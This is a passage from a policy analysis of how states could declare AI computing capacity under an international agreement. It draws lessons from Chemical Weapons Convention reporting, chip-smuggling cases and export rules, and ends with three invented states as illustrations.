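That is four times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The same building would hold fewer of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, but they would do more work. Each B200 needs about 2 kilowatts and performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them would perform about 7 × 10^25 operations in 90 days.

| Threshold | Operations | Time with 14,000 H100s | Time with 10,000 B200s |
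|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 30 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Ban, Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 50 hours | 31 hours |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 21 days | 13 days |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | 207 days | 129 days |

The government could probably find this site. The electricity company would know about the 20-megawatt connection, and 14,000 H100s at 2025 prices would cost about $440 million, enough to stand out in a small country's import figures even under a general tariff code. The exact number of chips would be harder to establish, because a 20-megawatt connection is consistent with 14,000 H100s, 10,000 B200s or a half-empty building. The landlord might know how many racks were in use, but only the cloud company would be sure to know what was in them.

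The training run is harder still to declare. If the developer used an 8-bit number format, which roughly doubles the speed of a B200, the site could perform 1.4 × 10^26 operations in the same 90 days and pass the Californian threshold as well. If the cloud company rented the chips to hundreds of customers for everyday use, there might be no large training run. The electricity bill could be much the same in both cases, so the government would need the cloud company's usage records to tell them apart, and perhaps an answer from a customer in a third country, over whom it might have no legal power.

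## Which lessons carry over to declarations of computing capacity

The argument from the chemical record to an agreement on AI has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Many states with weak administrations declared their chemical industry late or not at all.
2. Declaring computing capacity would take similar administrative work.
3. The drafters of an AI agreement should therefore expect similar failures and plan for them.

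The conclusion holds up better than the first premise, because states with good administrations also declared late.

### Testing the argument

Weak administration probably explains much of the early backlog of initial declarations and many of the longest delays since. It doesn't explain why the United States filed three years late, or why Belgium, Denmark, Ireland and Singapore were late for 2024. It's unclear how far it explains why 92 states sent nothing for that year, since some of them owed no declaration. It would be more accurate to assume that states of every kind declare late when they lack a law or when no senior official is paying attention.

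The second premise is plausible because collecting declarations of computing capacity involves much the same tasks as collecting chemical declarations. An office needs legal power over companies, a list of which ones to ask, a way to protect confidential figures and some means of checking them. The amount of work depends on the declaration threshold, since an official could have to contact only one or two companies or search the whole economy for those that must declare.

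Governments that handle an old reporting duty well apparently do not always handle a new one well, because the new duty has its own law, office and list of companies. The EU's data-centre scheme allows a rough test of this, since the same governments also file chemical declarations. The scheme's first round produced no usable data from six member states, yet all six filed with the OPCW on time for 2024, although one of them, Cyprus, had nothing to declare. Sweden also filed with the OPCW on time, but only 7 per cent of the estimated number of data centres in the country reported under the EU scheme. Drafters should therefore expect a poor first round of computing declarations even from well-run states.

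The conclusion follows less securely, because the chemical figures count states, whereas an AI agreement would mainly concern chips. The ten largest national markets are projected to hold 93 per cent of AI-oriented capacity in 2030, so the agreement would still cover most of the world's chips if every other state failed to declare. But if half of the remaining 7 per cent went undeclared, the missing capacity would equal about 85 sites of 20 megawatts, each able to pass the EU AI Act's training-compute threshold in three weeks.

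An agreement could also start with few members. MIRI, where Scher and his colleagues work, argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could make a halt to superintelligence effective without worldwide membership. Few governments in such a coalition would have weak administrations. But Scher and his colleagues want as many states as possible to join over time, and each new member would add to the administrative problem.

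Compliance with an AI agreement may also be worse than the chemical record suggests. Most states that declare only import totals reveal nothing they would mind others knowing. Computing capacity matters to governments for military and commercial reasons, so they would probably omit information on purpose more often, in addition to the ordinary neglect.

### How chips differ from chemicals

Advanced chips are in some ways easier to declare than chemicals. A few companies make most of them, whereas thousands of plants make declarable chemicals. Manufacturers can also mark each chip, which they can't do with a bulk chemical such as triethanolamine. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a unique digital or physical identifier for every state-of-the-art chip.

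Electricity use also makes large sites hard to hide, at least down to about 10 megawatts. A power reading is less informative if the building also houses other computers that use a lot of power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests keeping AI chips in separate buildings, away from sensitive military facilities, where inspections could expose secrets.

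Foreign ownership gives governments another way to get the data. Richardson and colleagues point out that a company's home government can regulate chips the company has already installed abroad, which complements export controls. The United States is the home government for about half of non-American data-centre investment.

Other differences make declarations less useful for computing capacity. Chips are easier to move than a chemical plant, and a valuable stock of them fits in a few crates. On 15 October 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers in the free-trade zone of the country's main airport, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The shippers had declared them as electric components and planned to send them to another Asian country without a permit. If each server held eight chips, as is common, the shipment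 contained 240 chips, fifteen times the threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft. Officials linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, one involving 72 servers.

A developer can also rent chips in another country, so a state might truthfully declare no capacity while its companies train large models abroad. The US government addressed this in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about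 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. A declaration would have to name large customers as well as list chips, because a list of chips alone would miss this kind of use.

Delay also does more damage when declarations cover computing capacity rather than chemicals. Under the chemical timetable, a training run that began on 1 January would not have to be declared until 15 months later, at the end of the following March. If the state then filed a year late, as Kuwait did, the delay would be 27 months. *Article VI*, a commentary on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the life of an AI chip at only a few years. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. After 27 months, a declaration could describe chips that the owner had already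 replaced and a model that nobody used any more.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also argue that dual use is a harder problem for AI, since sarin has no civilian use, while a cluster of chips can train either medical models or cyberweapons. This contrast is weaker for industry declarations, which mostly cover chemicals with civilian uses. A more serious difference is that a data centre can switch jobs overnight without changing its equipment. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly by installing special hardware. Governments would still need to know where the data centres were in order to verify them.

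### Nil declarations and reporting rates

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides one real test of compulsory nil declarations, because every state owed an initial declaration even if it had no chemical industry. The Secretariat therefore knew exactly which governments to approach, which it doesn't know for annual declarations, and all but Tonga eventually filed. This is good evidence for compulsory filing, but many initial declarations took years and a good deal of personal contact to obtain. An annual duty might need the same effort every year.

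Many states could truthfully send a nil declaration if the threshold were 10 megawatts, but far fewer could under a draft treaty on the same website. *Article II* gives examples of the chip clusters the treaty would cover, including a single large Nvidia server, three eight-chip H100 servers in one building and every supercomputer. A state whose only cluster was at a university could easily send a nil declaration by mistake. The form should therefore include a question about how officials searched for clusters, including which importers, universities and electricity companies they contacted.

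Once every member must report, the treaty body can calculate the reporting rate across all members, so that a state that sends nothing lowers the rate instead of being left out of the calculation. The treaty body should also publish the share of known chips that the declarations cover, so that a missing report from a state with many chips counts for more than one from a state with a single university cluster.

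Better statistics may not change how states report. The Arms Trade Treaty's secretariat already calculates its rates this way, and only 41 per cent of states reported on time for 2025. With accurate rates, the treaty body could at least see where to direct its help.

### Laws and help before the first deadline

The case for a model law rests mainly on the American delay and on the 1998 list, when every state with a law on record had filed something. Europe repeated the mistake of passing national laws late when it required data centres to report. The European Commission adopted the detailed reporting rules in March 2024, and *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide by the European Data Centre Association (EUDCA), gives 15 September 2024 as the first deadline for operators. That August, most member states had still not put the underlying directive into national law, according to Inside Energy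 & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024).

The United States took 14 months just to write its chemical regulations. The 120 days that Scher and colleagues would allow for an inventory of chips are therefore realistic only if states adopt both the law and the declaration forms before they join. Drafters could make this a condition of membership, but some states would then join later and leave their chips undeclared in the meantime.

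The body that collects computing declarations should also offer help without waiting for a request, since no state asked the OPCW for help with late declarations in 2012 or 2013. The OPCW now pairs experienced National Authorities with weaker ones, and ten states discussed five new partnerships in the year to July 2025. It also invited four decision-makers from one state to learn why their country needed a law and how to argue for a draft bill. Inviting decision-makers seems sensible, because training junior officials does little when the obstacle is a minister's indifference. But the OPCW has not shown that either programme reduces late declarations.

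The evidence that early help prevents omissions is weaker. Myanmar received a workshop before it joined the convention, but the United States accuses it of leaving sites out of its declarations.

### Operators and exporters as sources

If operators filed directly with the treaty body, a slow ministry could not delay their reports. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers only indirect support for this, because companies report to their governments rather than to the OPCW. The American case is encouraging because companies supplied their figures within months once the rules were in force.

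National laws would still be needed if companies filed their declarations directly with a treaty body. Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* notes that the OPCW cannot compel a private company in San Francisco to submit its AI model evaluations for review. A new treaty body could not compel a company to file either, unless the company's home state or the host state required it by law.

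Europe's results are also discouraging. Operators in countries without a national platform could file directly, but most of the estimated sites still did not report. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* describes some that reported impossible figures, with computers supposedly using more electricity than the whole building. A web form could reject such figures as the operator typed them in.

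The most serious gap arises when a landlord doesn't know what the tenants have installed. To close it, the Uptime Institute has proposed that whoever runs the computers report their capacity under an anonymous identifier once the equipment reaches a threshold of perhaps 100 to 250 kilowatts, or roughly 70 to 180 H100 AI chips. A treaty body would need to know which company is behind each identifier, but other states and competitors would not.

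Exporters' data would provide an independent check on declarations. For chemicals, this check has worked well for Schedule 1, where each notice covers a single shipment, and badly for Schedules 2 and 3, where the Secretariat compares annual totals. Chips are expensive and easy to mark, so governments could track them by shipment as they do Schedule 1 chemicals. If they used annual totals and general tariff codes instead, they should expect mismatches as common as those for Schedule 3.

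Even poor trade data can point to a state that has made no declaration but may have something to declare. They are less useful against smugglers, because a manufacturer knows its first customer but may not know later ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using records from suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment to find hidden sites. It also suggests that inspectors compare buildings with their design plans, as nuclear inspectors do, to rule out concealed rooms.

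### Deadlines and automatic consequences

Shorter deadlines for larger sites would make their reports more current. If sites above 10 megawatts reported every quarter, within 30 days, a training run that began on 1 January would appear in a report by 30 April, four months after it began instead of 15. Smaller sites could still report once a year.

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent for earlier deadlines, since it requires forecasts for Schedule 1 facilities before those for Schedule 2 and 3 plants. States with declarable plants are also mostly punctual, which suggests that large hosts of computing capacity could meet an earlier deadline. But the record doesn't show that an earlier deadline makes states more punctual. For 2026, a larger share of Schedule 1 forecasts arrived late than of Schedule 2 and 3 forecasts, though the numbers are too small to mean much.

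Automatic consequences have the least support from the chemical record, because the OPCW has never tried them for industry declarations. CITES, the treaty on international trade in endangered species, provides a better test. If a state fails to send annual reports for three consecutive years without adequate justification, the treaty's Standing Committee can recommend that other members stop trading with it in the species the treaty covers.

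CITES recommendations to suspend trade have had mixed results. São Tomé and Príncipe came under one in May 2022 and took 34 months to send the missing reports, according to CITES's *Withdrawal of recommendation to suspend trade for non-submission of annual reports* (2025). Grenada has been under one since March 2016 and was still on a 2025 list from Japan's trade ministry, METI. A penalty that takes three years to begin and nearly three more to work would be far too slow for declarations of chips.

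The consequence could instead be an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that anomalies in data on power, chip exports and cloud use should trigger one automatically. They argue that states seldom request a challenge inspection of a country with a powerful patron, so inspections should not depend on one state accusing another. An automatic trigger would fix a weakness of the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose Secretariat cannot start a challenge inspection itself, but it could also overwhelm the inspectors. If every transfer discrepancy for 2023 had triggered a visit, the OPCW would have needed 567 extra inspections, almost three times the number it carried out at industrial sites in 2024. An automatic trigger would make sense only if innocent mismatches became rare.

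### Help, penalties or supplier data

The OPCW's Secretariat favours helping states first, an approach for which Chayes and Chayes supplied the theory. The best argument for it is that it has worked. Most of the overdue initial declarations arrived after the Secretariat approached individual governments, and many came from states with little to hide. Penalties would fall hardest on the smallest offices and could lead a late state to stop reporting altogether. The OPCW also reports that tailoring its help to each country has improved national laws. But help does little about Denmark's habitual lateness or a concealed weapons plant. Help was also slow to arrive, since the Secretariat's first assistance project began almost three years after the first deadline.

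Scher and colleagues would rely more on incentives. Their draft would offer members benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and allows economic sanctions if these benefits are not enough. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's reasoning supports this, because a demanding agreement gives states more to gain by cheating. Unlike the OPCW, an AI treaty body could also have influence over a product that nearly every government wants. Suppliers can withhold chips before delivery without proving bad faith.

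Malaysia's response to a recent American rule shows how quickly that kind of pressure gets a government's attention. The rule, of November 2026, requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Two days after Washington released the text, a Malaysian minister said the government would notify 117 approved data-centre projects of the requirements once it had official word of them (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). The next day a deputy minister announced a review of chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026). These were only announcements, and the rule concerns China's access to chips, not late paperwork. Still, they came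 within three days, while the OPCW waited more than six years after its 2007 request for punctuality to improve.

The financial costs came just as quickly. Three days before the rule appeared, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that, according to bankers, about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled. Malaysia had attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of the year, according to Mustaffa (2026) in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*. Losses on that scale would be far out of proportion to a late declaration.

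Making access to chips depend on filing declarations also raises a fairness problem. The United States and China design their own chips, so the threat of losing access would mainly affect countries that import them. When CITES listed seven states that had missed three years of reports, the list included Liberia, Malawi and Mali. A similar rule for chips could cut off universities in countries that already have very little computing power, while a rich state that filed two weeks late every year would lose nothing.

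Governments may also resist on grounds of sovereignty. In January 2025 the United States issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers for chip licences. Four months later, after protests from industry and partner countries, it announced that it would not enforce the rule. Singapore's government responded to the 2026 rule by defending the country as a "trusted international business hub" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). It added that it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws. A multilateral body with published criteria might meet less resistance than one exporter acting alone, but only if the exporting states applied those criteria to their allies too.

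Collecting data from suppliers and operators avoids some of these difficulties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes starting with six companies, a far smaller task than building offices in over a hundred countries. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose monitoring mainly through continuous data on electricity, chip exports and cloud use, with inspections as a second layer. American exporters already have to report shipments made under the exception for American-owned buyers. A host government's weakness would matter less under such a system, and the government would find it harder to hide a large site.

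However, the system would depend heavily on the countries where the companies are based. A host state might reasonably object if the US government knew more about a building on its territory than its own ministers did. It could insist on receiving every report at the same time as the treaty body. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes sovereignty over computing as a range from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers. Supplier data would also be incomplete if Chinese manufacturers did not take part.

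The analysis would also need funding. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Collecting declarations mostly does not require such engineers, but judging whether a site's reported use is plausible might. If every member had to hire its own experts, poorer states would struggle most, so a shared staff paid for by the main chip-producing and host countries would be fairer.

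Supplier data is probably the best starting point for large sites, because it depends on the fewest functioning offices. Helping host states would then enable them to check that data. Penalties are easiest to justify for long delays at large sites, and they should fall on whoever is withholding the information, often a company.

### Three invented states

Sorrel, Calder and Merrin are invented members of an AI agreement. Sorrel has no large data centre. Calder hosts the 20-megawatt site from the previous section, where a foreign cloud company runs about 14,000 H100s. Merrin has a busy free port through which traders re-export AI servers.

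| Design choice | Sorrel | Calder | Merrin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory nil declaration | Useful if officials explain how they searched | Does not apply | Could be true of data centres and still miss chips in the port |
| Model law and filing help | Its main need | Needed for access to the site | Needed to extend customs powers to the port |
| Direct filing by operators | Little to file | The main source of data | Misses traders, who run no data centre |
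| Exporters' data | A check on the nil declaration | A check on the number of chips | The main source of data |
| Shorter deadlines | Unnecessary | Quarterly reports | Notice before each shipment |
| Rates over all states | Its silence would lower the rate | A gap would lower the share of chips covered | Chips in transit could count twice |
| Automatic consequences | An offer of help | Penalties for the cloud company | Loss of the trader's permit |

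Sorrel's official knows of no large data centre and sends a nil declaration, but the chip maker's records list 40 H100s sold to the national university. The chips use about 56 kilowatts, too little to stand out in the electricity company's accounts. The declaration is correct if the threshold is 10 megawatts but false if it is 16 H100s. In that case, the treaty body writes to the official, who calls the university and corrects the form. Cutting off Sorrel's chip supply over the mistake would stop the university from replacing its computer without making anyone safer.

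Calder's figures come from the cloud company, which reports 14,000 chips every quarter to both the treaty body and Calder's government. Exporters' records show that 16,000 went to the site. Running all 16,000 would take 22.4 megawatts, more than the site's connection can supply, so some of the chips must be idle, in storage or somewhere else. The company can resolve the discrepancy by listing the identifier and location of each chip. If it refuses, Calder may have neither the expertise nor the influence to make it comply. The company's home government has that influence, and suspending the company's purchases would be fairer than suspending Calder's.

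The company should also name any customer that rents more than an agreed amount of computing capacity. Otherwise, a developer in a third country could use all 14,000 chips for a training run without appearing in any declaration.

Merrin is the hardest case. Its traders import 1,000 eight-chip servers in a year and declare the re-export of 900. The other 100 contain 800 chips, which would need about 1.1 megawatts and could run in an ordinary-looking building almost anywhere. If Merrin declared only annual totals, it might list all 800 as its own stock and learn of the error more than a year later, if at all. If each shipment required a notice and confirmation from the buyer's country, the gap would appear within weeks.

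A smuggler could still relabel the servers as electric components, as happened in Malaysia, so Merrin's customs officers would also have to open some crates. Halting all chip shipments through the port would punish the buyers of the 900 servers that its traders declared properly. A better response would be to suspend the permit of the trader who cannot account for the other 100, and to impose wider restrictions only if Merrin refused to investigate.
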